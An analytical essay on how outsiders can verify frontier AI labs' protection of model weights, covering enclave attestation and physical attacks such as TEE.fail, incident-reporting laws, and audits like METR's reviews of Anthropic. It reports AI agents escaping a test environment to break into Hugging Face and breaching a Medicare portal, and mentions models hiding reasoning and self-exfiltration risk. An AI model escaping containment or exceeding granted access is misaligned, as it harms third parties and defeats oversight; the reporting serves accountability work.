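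Training a frontier model takes many racks of machines. On Asad and Grunseid's system, turning on the protection blocked direct transfers between accelerators in different machines, so the data had to go through the processors instead. They did not measure the delay this caused. A new standard should allow direct transfers with the protection on, but their system did not yet support it. The case for protected hardware is therefore much better established for serving a finished model than for training one.

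These results also apply only to NVIDIA's chips, so the accelerators that Google and Amazon design need separate evidence. If an accelerator has no protection of its own, an operator can attach it to an enclave on the processor, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this approach is "not airtight" because data travels between the two chips unencrypted.

### Who gets to check the evidence?

Apple has gone furthest in letting outsiders check its claims. Its Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple promised to publish the software for every version it deploys and to record each version in a public, tamper-evident log (quoted in Willison, 2024). A user's device sends data only to servers whose attested software appears in that log. Researchers can inspect the releases, check the log's consistency and run a release on a Mac,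 according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024). Apple also published the source code of some components. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the system allows no special access that would let its staff bypass the privacy protections, even during an outage.

These measures protect users' data, but Apple could keep every promise in the log while someone copied one of its models from a research server. Some of the machines will also be in another company's buildings. Apple confirmed in June 2026 that its new cloud model would run on NVIDIA accelerators in Google's cloud (Richmond, 2026, *Apple Will Run Advanced AI Model on Nvidia GPUs via Google Cloud*). Sina's *苹果确认采用英伟达GPU 顶级云端AI部署在谷歌云* (2026) describes this as an extension of Private Cloud Compute.

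Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic designed a system that can keep model weights from the cloud provider and the customer, keep users' data from the cloud provider and the developer, or do both. Their paper presents a reference design and doesn't describe how Anthropic runs Claude.

NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal, launched in October 2026, lets a developer rent whole servers from another company without giving that company access to the protected area. This addresses habryka's worry about cloud staff more directly than a contract could, provided the hardware withstands their attempts to get in. But NVIDIA says the labs verify the environment themselves.

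| System | What it protects | Who checks the attestation | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Users' data | Each user's device | The published software and the log |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design | Weights, users' data or both | The developer for weights, the customer for data | The enclave's code, if the developer publishes it |
| NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal | Weights and data | The developer | Only what the developer chooses to share |

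A developer could pass its attestation reports on to an auditor. The auditor would send a random number for the chips to include in their next report, so the developer could not reuse an old one. But no number of genuine reports would show whether the developer had also given the key to an unprotected machine. An iPhone can enforce Apple's rule because the data is still on the phone when it checks whether to send it, whereas the developer already holds the secret weights and can make exceptions.

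How much an outsider can learn therefore depends on where the key server is. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places:

- **The developer's cloud account.** This is the most convenient, but an administrator, or a thief with an administrator's login, could edit the rules and decrypt the weights. An auditor would have to check the staff who can approve a key release as carefully as those who can copy the files.
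- **A machine the developer owns.** The cloud provider can no longer change the rules, but the developer has to build and protect the key server itself.
- **Inside the enclave.** The key originates there and never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring this.

An outsider could check the third arrangement best, because the key server's software would have its own fingerprint and its published code would show the conditions for releasing a key.

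### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on these protections, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, all of which require physical access to the server. According to SecurityWeek, the first two captured valuable data from servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail also works on the newer DDR5, and therefore against the latest protections from Intel and AMD.

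Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, report that they extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that were fully up to date and that Intel's system rated as trusted. These keys let them sign false reports. They also ran unprotected work on NVIDIA accelerators while still passing NVIDIA's attestation, and could present a report from another computer's accelerator as their own. NVIDIA's scheme was vulnerable because it relies on the processor next to the accelerator. The tests covered Intel and AMD processors, so they do not show whether racks with NVIDIA's own Vera processors have the same weakness.

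Earlier research had estimated that the equipment for this kind of attack cost about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues did it for under $1,000. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an account saying the attack takes three minutes. Few outsiders could get this access in a guarded data centre, but some of the operator's staff could.

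SC Media reports that Intel and AMD published advisories but treat physical attacks as out of scope, and that neither plans a fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change how its current processors encrypt memory. The makers' position is consistent with the chips' intended use in data centres whose operators keep attackers away from the hardware. Chuang and colleagues conclude that users of TEEs "must ensure they trust their cloud."

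### When the operator is one of the suspects

That advice is little help to someone who wants attestation because they don't trust the cloud. The dishonest cloud executive in habryka's example could extract a key from one of the servers and use it to forge a report from a secure machine that didn't exist. The developer's key server would accept the report and send the real decryption key, so the executive would both deceive the verifier and gain access to the weights.

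A developer that owns its data centre has no reason to steal its own weights, but it might want to overstate its security. If it could forge reports, a regulator would need some evidence about the building to rely on them.

Chuang and colleagues describe two defences that some blockchain projects are adopting. A verifier can require proof that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accept only processors on a list of those known to be in one. For an AI lab, the list might contain processors that an inspector had seen in a locked room. This would stop someone from using a key extracted from a second-hand server, but it would not stop an operator from attacking a listed processor after the inspector had left.

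*AViD Workshop 2026* suggests enclosures that prevent or record tampering, and sensors outside the chips that measure signals such as power use. Someone independent would have to install and check these, so an outsider who distrusts the operator still needs physical access to the building.

Forgery would also be possible without opening a server if the chipmaker kept copies of the fused keys or a spy stole them.

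### The copy that no machine reports

Even if nobody could forge a report, attestation would cover only the machines that take part in it. Suppose a lab runs its model on 1,000 servers that all pass every day, but an engineer saved an unencrypted copy of the finished weights to a backup disk before the lab encrypted them. If someone steals the disk, all the servers will still pass, and their reports will be accurate.

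Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge this limit, warning that insecure backups may expose the weights. Their design doesn't cover backups or training. A developer could therefore truthfully claim that "all our production servers run in attested hardware" even if a foreign government already has its weights.

Several measures would make an unseen copy less likely.

**Encrypting the weights from the start.** For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest training inside an enclave, so that even the developer never has direct access to the weights. This would slow training. It would also make engineering harder, because the protection disables some of the tools engineers use to time and debug their programs. Encrypting only at the end of training is easier, but the developer then has to destroy every unencrypted version, and an outsider has to believe that it did.

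Proofs of memory erasure could help show that a particular machine does not hold the weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions a proposal by Mauricio Baker of RAND to build on such proofs. In one version, a verifier fills a machine's memory with random data, then sends queries that the machine can answer in time only if it has kept all the data, which leaves no room for the weights. The proof covers only the memory that the verifier filled, so it cannot rule out a copy stored elsewhere, such as on a disconnected disk.

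Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging each use of the key server and, for especially risky models, keeping the server offline except when a machine needs a key. An auditor could compare the log with records of machines starting up. For example, if the key server released a key 5,200 times in a quarter and approved machines started only 5,150 times, the auditor would have at least 50 releases to investigate. The log covers every decryption only if the key has never existed outside an enclave, because a thief who copied the key could decrypt a stolen file elsewhere without adding an entry.

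Each NVIDIA accelerator has its own fused key, so a lab could use these keys to inventory its accelerators, and an auditor could compare the inventory with purchase records and cloud bills. This might expose a cluster that the lab had forgotten or concealed. It would not find a thief's machines, or copies of the weights stored without an accelerator, since a 2-terabyte copy fits on an ordinary disk.

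Anthropic has also committed to building a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign a model's answers so that others could trace them to a specific set of weights. This would help an auditor confirm that the model on sale is the one evaluators tested. It would not expose a stolen copy, because a thief could run the model without signing its answers.

Suppose a lab encrypted its weights from the start of training, never let the key leave an enclave, published the code and had its machines inspected. An outsider could then conclude that nobody had obtained a readable copy unless the approved software had a flaw, the chips or encryption failed, or someone physically attacked the hardware. This is a much stronger claim than any developer's access log supports, and the outsider could investigate each of those possibilities. However, the lab would have to adopt the system before it started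 training, because the hardware cannot rule out copies that someone made before the protection was on.

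## Would mandatory incident reports reveal weak security?

If a developer discovers that someone has copied its weights, the law might require it to tell a regulator or the public. The table compares six sets of rules that could apply. The California entry follows the enacted text of SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The entry for New York's RAISE Act draws on the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) and the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. CIRCIA is a US law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its rule for listed companies in 2023.

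| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Access to, changes to or theft of weights that results in death or bodily injury, and three other kinds of incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
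| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same incidents | 72 hours after the developer knows of one or reasonably believes it happened | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Yearly reports from that office |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing by default |
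| EU Code of Practice | The same, and serious cybersecurity breaches, including the copying of weights | Five days for such a breach; two to 15 days for other incidents | The same | Nothing by default |
| CIRCIA, not yet in force | A substantial cyber incident at a covered company | 72 hours after the company reasonably believes it happened | The US cybersecurity agency CISA | Anonymised findings every quarter |
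| SEC rule | A cyber incident that a listed company judges material to investors | Four business days after that judgement | Investors | The company's filing |

### California counts a theft only if someone is hurt

SB 53 makes theft of weights reportable only when death or bodily injury follows. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explainer written as the bill was changing, attributes that condition to new amendments. Arnold and Llerena (2026) say in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York and Illinois use the same definition of a reportable incident. They argue that theft of a model should be reportable even if it has harmed nobody.

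The condition delays the report until it is least useful. Suppose a thief copies a model in March and someone uses it in an attack that injures people the following year. The developer doesn't have to report the theft until it learns that people were hurt and that its stolen model was involved. During that year, the authorities could have watched for the model or warned likely targets.

SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers defines incidents more broadly, so a theft that causes loss of property also counts. The reporting duty doesn't use that definition. It helps determine which employees the law protects, namely those responsible for managing the risk of such incidents.

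The state would learn little about a developer's security even from a reportable theft. On the form, the developer must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer does not have to say when the intruder first got in, how long it took to notice, or whether its own monitoring or an outsider alerted it. Those three facts would be the best evidence of weak security, and disclosing them would not help another thief much once the developer had closed the route.

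### One theft under each set of rules

Suppose an intruder copies 40 per cent of an unreleased model's weights on 1 February 2027. Nobody is hurt, and the lab finds out on Monday 3 May.

The lab does not have to report the theft to California or New York, and the theft will not appear in California's yearly summary. New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours makes no difference because it never starts to run. However, California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so the lab could be penalized for a press release claiming that nobody had ever copied its weights, but not for staying silent.

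**The EU.** A lab that has signed the Code of Practice should tell the AI Office by 8 May, send it updates at least every four weeks, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Code is the only text in the table that mentions copying weights without requiring an injury. But the lab has to judge whether the breach was "serious", and it might argue that copying 40 per cent of a model was not. It might also dispute whether the Act covers a model it has not yet put on the EU market. A lab that has not signed (Meta declined to in 2025) would use the Act's own definition, and could say that the copying had not yet led to serious harm to anyone's health or property.

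If the CIRCIA rule were in force and covered the lab, CISA would learn of the theft by 6 May, but neither is certain. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported on 10 November that the final rule had been with the White House since 1 October, a year after the legal deadline for finishing it. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, though others may do so voluntarily. Under the version of the rule that CISA proposed in 2024, a substantial loss of confidentiality would have to be reported, and this theft fits that description well.

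**The SEC.** If the lab belongs to a listed company, its lawyers must decide without unreasonable delay whether the theft is material, meaning that a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. If they decide on 10 May that it is, the company must disclose it in a public SEC filing by 14 May, unless the US Attorney General allows a delay for national security or public safety. Because the test concerns investors, the theft of a partial copy of one model could be immaterial to a company as large as Alphabet even if the copy would be dangerous in the wrong hands. A privately owned lab does not have to make this disclosure.

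So at best two agencies would know within a week and the public within two weeks, and at worst the lab would tell nobody without breaking any reporting law. In every case the intruder would already have had a three-month head start, because the deadlines run from the day the lab discovers the intrusion or later, and none of these rules sets a deadline for discovering it. A lab with poor monitoring can therefore comply fully while filing fewer reports than a careful one.

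### What the incidents of 2026 revealed about the rules

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's law, SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

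Arnold and Llerena explain why the attack probably fell outside the law. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, well beyond anything Hugging Face suffered. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer might need a long investigation to establish all of that, even though reports are meant to start investigations.

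The state's defence is that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable for an incident like a stolen laptop, but harder to defend for an autonomous attack on another company. Even OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after such an attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, state officials recommended wider incident reporting, independent testing and emergency shutdown powers, but these remain proposals (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

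A wider reporting trigger would not have produced an early report if OpenAI did not understand what it was seeing. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to the broadcaster KQED. OpenAI's later technical report showed that it had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Until July, an outsider would have been wrong to take OpenAI's silence as reassurance, even if nobody at the company was hiding anything.

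### Two incidents that outsiders learned of late

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from an employee discussion forum. The New York Times revealed this in July 2024. According to the newspaper, executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but decided not to announce it publicly, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and did not inform the FBI.

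The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, so no weights were stolen. But OpenAI detected the intrusion, decided on its own that it was unimportant to outsiders, and said nothing for more than a year. SB 53 would not require OpenAI to report the same intrusion today, because the hacker stole messages rather than weights and nobody was injured.

In the other case, a developer's model got into someone else's system. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, as Information Age reported in November 2026 in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". No weights were at stake here either, but a breach of a government's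 own system is about as strong a reason to notify that government as a developer could have, and the government still took about three months to find out.

### Why silence is weak evidence

If outsiders hear of no theft of a developer's model weights, the developer may be secure, or it may have failed to notice a theft, noticed one that no law required it to report, or decided to hide one.

Companies sometimes hide breaches even when the law clearly requires them to disclose them. In 2016 hackers took data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme and kept quiet for a year, although state laws required it to notify people. A jury convicted Uber's former security chief in 2022 for his part in the cover-up. Unisys, a listed technology company, told investors that its cyber risks were hypothetical when it knew that intruders had already taken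 gigabytes of its data. It paid the SEC a $4 million penalty in 2024.

An outsider can allow for concealment and narrow laws by multiplying *d*, the chance that the developer would detect a theft, by *r*, the chance that a detected theft would become public. Silence should then change an initial estimate *p* to

*p*(1 − *dr*) / (1 − *pdr*).

Suppose an outsider again starts from an invented 10 per cent estimate that a theft has occurred. If the developer would detect 90 per cent of thefts but only 20 per cent of those would become public, silence lowers the estimate to just over 8 per cent. Swapping the two figures gives the same result. If both are 90 per cent, the estimate drops to about 2 per cent. Because *d* and *r* multiply, silence gives outsiders little reassurance when either is low, even with excellent monitoring or a strict reporting law.

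If signatories follow the Code, *r* is higher for the AI Office than for a newspaper reader, so regulators can be better placed than the public. But *d* is the same for both.

### What breach-notification laws did in other sectors

In 2002 California passed the first US state law requiring organizations to notify people of data breaches, and the other states followed. In 2005 the law exposed a breach that might otherwise have stayed private, when the data broker ChoicePoint had to tell about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their records. After a public outcry, ChoicePoint also notified people who were equally affected but lived in states without such a law, bringing the total to about 145,000.

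A duty to report can also change how many incidents a regulator hears about. The UK's data protection regulator received about 3,300 breach reports in the year before the EU's data protection law took effect in May 2018, and about 13,800 in the year after. Security surely did not become four times worse. More than four-fifths of the new cases needed no further action from the organisation concerned, so much of the increase was minor or precautionary. Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* records that critics of CIRCIA also fear a broad definition could flood CISA with low-impact reports.

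The effect on security itself looks smaller. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared US states before and after they adopted notification laws and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by an average of 6.1 per cent. Part of that reduction probably came from consumers, who could cancel a card or watch their accounts after being notified. Nobody can disable a stolen copy of a model's weights, so a law on weights would have to work mainly by pushing developers to improve their security.

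There is some evidence that companies respond to such pressure. Security chiefs interviewed for a 2007 University of California, Berkeley study said that breach notification laws had raised the standing of security within their companies and encouraged encryption, since many states excused companies from notifying people if the lost data was encrypted. A reporting law for weights could similarly require less of a developer that lost an encrypted file and could show that the key was safe. This would reward developers for adopting hardware protections that few have reason to adopt now.

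Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) studied cyberattacks on US listed companies. When someone else revealed an attack that a company had withheld, the company's shares fell by about 3.6 per cent that month, compared with 0.7 per cent for attacks that companies disclosed themselves. Amir and colleagues concluded that managers tend to withhold the more serious attacks. Investors may also have been punishing the concealment, which would explain part of the gap. Either way, the attacks that companies disclose voluntarily are a poor guide to the ones they withhold.

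All of this research concerns crimes with many victims, who notice strange charges and complain. Banks can then trace the fraud to the company that lost the data. A spy agency running a stolen model in its own data centre leaves no similar evidence, so a developer that hid a theft of weights would run less risk of exposure than Uber did.

### How silence could become informative

The simplest change would be to require each developer to file a signed statement every quarter, even if it had found nothing. In that case, the statement would read, "We know of no unauthorised copying of our weights since our last statement." A company that had decided not to report a theft would then have to lie in writing, which executives avoid more carefully than omissions. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months, so this would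 add little paperwork.

Such a statement would still be worth little from a developer that cannot detect theft. The developer should therefore also disclose in it whether its defenders noticed the latest unannounced red-team exercise, and how quickly, so that the regulator can estimate *d* at least roughly.

Reports of near misses would also help. A developer might have to report every unauthorised read of a weight file, and every alarm about outgoing data that its staff could not explain within three days. A large company that reported none in a year would warrant an inspection. The objection that there would be too many reports to handle is weaker here than it is for CIRCIA, because only a handful of companies hold frontier weights. However, developers might look less hard for problems so that they have less to report. Aviation addresses this by protecting people who come forward. US pilots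 can report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest letting AI companies anonymise and combine some reports, so that nobody suffers for finding a problem.

Concealment, by contrast, needs heavy penalties, and the current ones are small. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. For a lab that thought it had a one in five chance of being caught, the expected fine for hiding a reportable theft would be at most $200,000, far less than the likely damage to its reputation from admitting it. The penalties also apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so smaller frontier developers must report incidents but face no fine under SB 53 if they don't.

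That leaves insiders as the most likely source of the truth. SB 53 protects certain employees who go to the state Attorney General or a federal authority, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. A security engineer who guards the weights probably qualifies, but a contractor who notices strange traffic at a data centre does not. The engineer must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. Failing to report a theft that has hurt nobody does not in itself break the reporting rule, so to disclose one, the engineer would have to show that the theft was dangerous or that the company had violated another part of the law, such as its duty to follow its own safety framework.

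## Can a confidential audit with a public letter convince outsiders?

Some of the best evidence about a developer's security would help a thief if it became public. In a confidential audit, the developer shows this evidence to an outside auditor, who keeps it secret and publishes a signed conclusion in an attestation letter (unrelated to the attestation that chips perform). Accountants do something similar when they sign a SOC 2 opinion.

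Someone who reads only the letter cannot repeat the audit, so they have to rely on the auditor's competence, access, independence and freedom to report a bad result. An expert on AI models may not notice that an emergency account skips the approval step. A skilled network auditor will miss it too if the developer shows them only the product servers. An auditor who hopes for more work from the developer has a reason to describe the problem gently, and one who needs the developer's permission to publish may be unable to describe it at all.

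If the developer can block the letter but not change it, any letter that is published is still the auditor's own opinion, although the developer could withhold an unfavorable one and hire another auditor. If the developer can also rewrite the letter, outsiders can't be sure that it gives the auditor's opinion.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

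| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One AI system from the outside, with some internal documents and written statements | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the models' internals, safety documents, decision records, past incidents and staff in several teams | Problems in systems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
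| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware and premises, with several independently chosen teams | Completely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year.

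Information security, including theft of weights, is one of the four areas of risk they want auditors to cover. They warn that a company may protect its product well while leaving its training systems and weight storage exposed. They would let a lead auditor hand security work to specialists, as long as the lead auditor sees the results and checks for gaps.

The levels measure how hard it would be for the developer to mislead the auditor, not how strong a thief the defences could stop. An auditor could be very sure that a lab's security is very poor. But the level an audit needs depends on the claim. AAL-2 could support a claim that two-person approval worked in the systems the auditor sampled. The claim "Criminal groups are unlikely to be able to copy our weights" covers every copy. An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the systems outside the sample resemble those inside it, but a thief would look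 for an exception, so this claim needs AAL-3 and serious attack tests.

Even AAL-3 would not be enough to verify security against state attackers, because it does not rule out zero-days in widely used software. AAL-4 would make it much harder for a developer to hide a theft or an unlisted copy, but the auditors would still need a team that could imitate a state attacker.

### What METR's reviews show about the method

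The closest existing example is METR's series of reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. Brundage and colleagues, three of whom work at METR, count an early review among the first AAL-1 audits.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal team and sample test data. METR asked the company to confirm a checklist of assumptions in writing. METR then sought interviews with employees who had not seen the answers, to check whether their accounts matched. It managed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

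METR learned more by asking Anthropic to elaborate on its answers. Anthropic first said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to hide what it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR published its disagreements and graded them by whether they threatened the report's main conclusion. It listed nine minor issues, three significant ones and no critical ones. An earlier draft had 17 minor and six significant issues, and Anthropic addressed many of them before publication. In 2026 METR began publishing its review of the original report alongside its review of the corrected one, so readers could see what had been wrong.

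In March 2026 METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found several supporting claims weak. In May it was blunter about a report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". It accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence.

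An auditor with the private version of a report can also see whether the public one is too confident. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version added that a factor above 2 seemed plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

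### How free is METR to criticise?

Anthropic has given METR different terms for different reviews. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted anything they wrote but did neither. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers could at least see how much they were taking on trust.

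METR also had much more access for this assessment than Jurkovic and colleagues had for their review. By 15 October 2026, Anthropic had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the team's six members use company hardware and work in Anthropic's offices, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. Brundage and colleagues suggest embedding auditors like this as one way to achieve the continuous monitoring that AAL-3 requires.

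According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is still not independent enough, because some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, it works in a building that hosts some lab employees, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. The criticism METR published in May is evidence that it does not simply approve what Anthropic writes. But in 2025, and again in March, May and November 2026, METR accepted Anthropic's view that the risk was low, so those reviews don't show what would happen if METR concluded that a risk was high.

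The reviews also do not establish whether someone could steal the weights. The 2025 review covered nine ways a model could cause harm, one of which was copying itself out of Anthropic's systems. METR agreed that this added little risk, but it largely took the controls that would stop the copying as given and described no test of them. Anthropic's case rested partly on the model being too unreliable for complex tasks, which would not limit a human thief. The later reviews concerned misbehaving models and automated research. The closest thing to a security check was the three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring, which METR said covered only a subset of the company's agent monitoring and security systems.

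An auditor of weight security could borrow METR's checklist. The head of security could confirm in writing that the inventory includes every copy, that no one person can export the weights, and that staff have explained every large transfer in the past year. The auditor could then put the same questions to engineers who had not seen the answers.

### When does a developer have to accept a review?

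Anthropic's policy requires external review of a Risk Report only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report is so heavily redacted that readers could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Doubts about weight security alone do not require a review.

Since 29 April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review of all or part of a report, so it could request a review of the weight-security appendix alone. According to thezvi, it had not used this power on the August report, and no earlier use appears in Anthropic's log of policy changes up to July. The trust must also approve the reviewers.

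In a full review, the reviewers receive a version with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They can criticise the company as long as they keep confidential information secret, and they judge whether its redactions are reasonable. This could resolve much of the uncertainty about the six caveats missing from Anthropic's August list of security controls. A reviewer could write that none of the six leaves a copy of the weights unprotected, or that two do, without revealing which.

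However, the reviewer only reads a report and asks follow-up questions for 30 days, without inspecting servers. Anthropic requires reviewers to have expertise in testing models for dangerous capabilities but does not mention expertise in network security. Its policy allows it to divide a report among several reviewers, so it could give the security appendix to a specialist, but it does not have to.

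OpenAI's April 2025 framework listed security controls that included regular validation by third-party auditors and public summaries of the findings, though OpenAI did not specify what a summary would contain. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them, but it does not require developers to hire any third parties. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to work with external "auditors or evaluators". A company could apparently keep that pledge by letting outsiders test its models but not examine its security.

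Google, Meta and OpenAI have also accepted outside review. With Anthropic, they took part in the pilot that produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger from AI agents inside the companies. But Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually negotiate such work case by case, in confidential contracts, so outsiders can rarely compare the terms.

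### How to keep the auditor from becoming the leak

An auditor who holds information about a developer's security weaknesses becomes a target for anyone trying to steal the developer's weights. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to its models by code names.

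*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts the dangers of outside access into seven categories, including model theft, stolen login details and access that continues after the work ends. The study, which Google supported, concerns people who test models, but stolen logins and lingering access are just as dangerous in a security audit. Its recommendations include giving outsiders only the access they need, for a limited time.

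A security auditor can do much of the work without access to the weights. Permission settings, access logs and a dummy file are enough to check who could copy the real weights file. The auditor could study these on the developer's premises, using a computer that cannot send data out.

If the developer owns that computer, though, it may see what the auditor is examining and fix problems just before the auditor reaches them. Brundage and colleagues want to prevent audited companies from observing or influencing the tests. The auditor could guard against this by taking a complete, sealed copy of the year's access log on the first day and only then choosing which entries to check.

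### What an informative letter would contain

An auditor could write, "In our opinion, the company has appropriate controls to protect its model weights." That could be true of a lab that stops only amateurs. A more useful letter, for an imaginary lab, might read:

> We examined how well the company protected the weights of its four most capable models from criminal groups and ordinary employees between 1 October 2025 and 30 September 2026. We did not consider attacks by states or by the 18 people who are allowed to copy the weights. We used RAND's SL3 benchmark, published in 2024. We covered all the company's own clusters and the copies at one cloud provider. A second provider, which holds copies of two of the models, refused us access. Five auditors spent 14 weeks inspecting settings, searching for unlisted copies and checking 300 randomly chosen accesses. A separate team, starting with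 an employee's laptop, tried for 12 weeks to copy a dummy file. The team failed, and the company detected it on the ninth day. The company met all but three of the SL3 measures throughout the year. In our opinion, the attackers we considered would probably have failed at the sites we examined, as those sites stood on 30 September. We found one critical exception. The company has fixed it, we have retested it, and there is no sign in the logs that anyone used it. We also found three significant exceptions, one of which remains open, and 11 minor ones. The company did not let us interview contractors, so we are less confident about insiders. The company paid us a fixed fee in advance, equal to 6 per cent of our annual income. It could correct errors and remove technical details, but could not change our conclusions. This letter expires on 31 March 2027, or earlier if the company moves weights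 to a new site or discovers a break-in.

A government worried about foreign spies can see that the letter does not address them, and a customer can see that nobody checked the second cloud provider. The letter also separates the measures the company met from the auditor's opinion about which attackers would fail.

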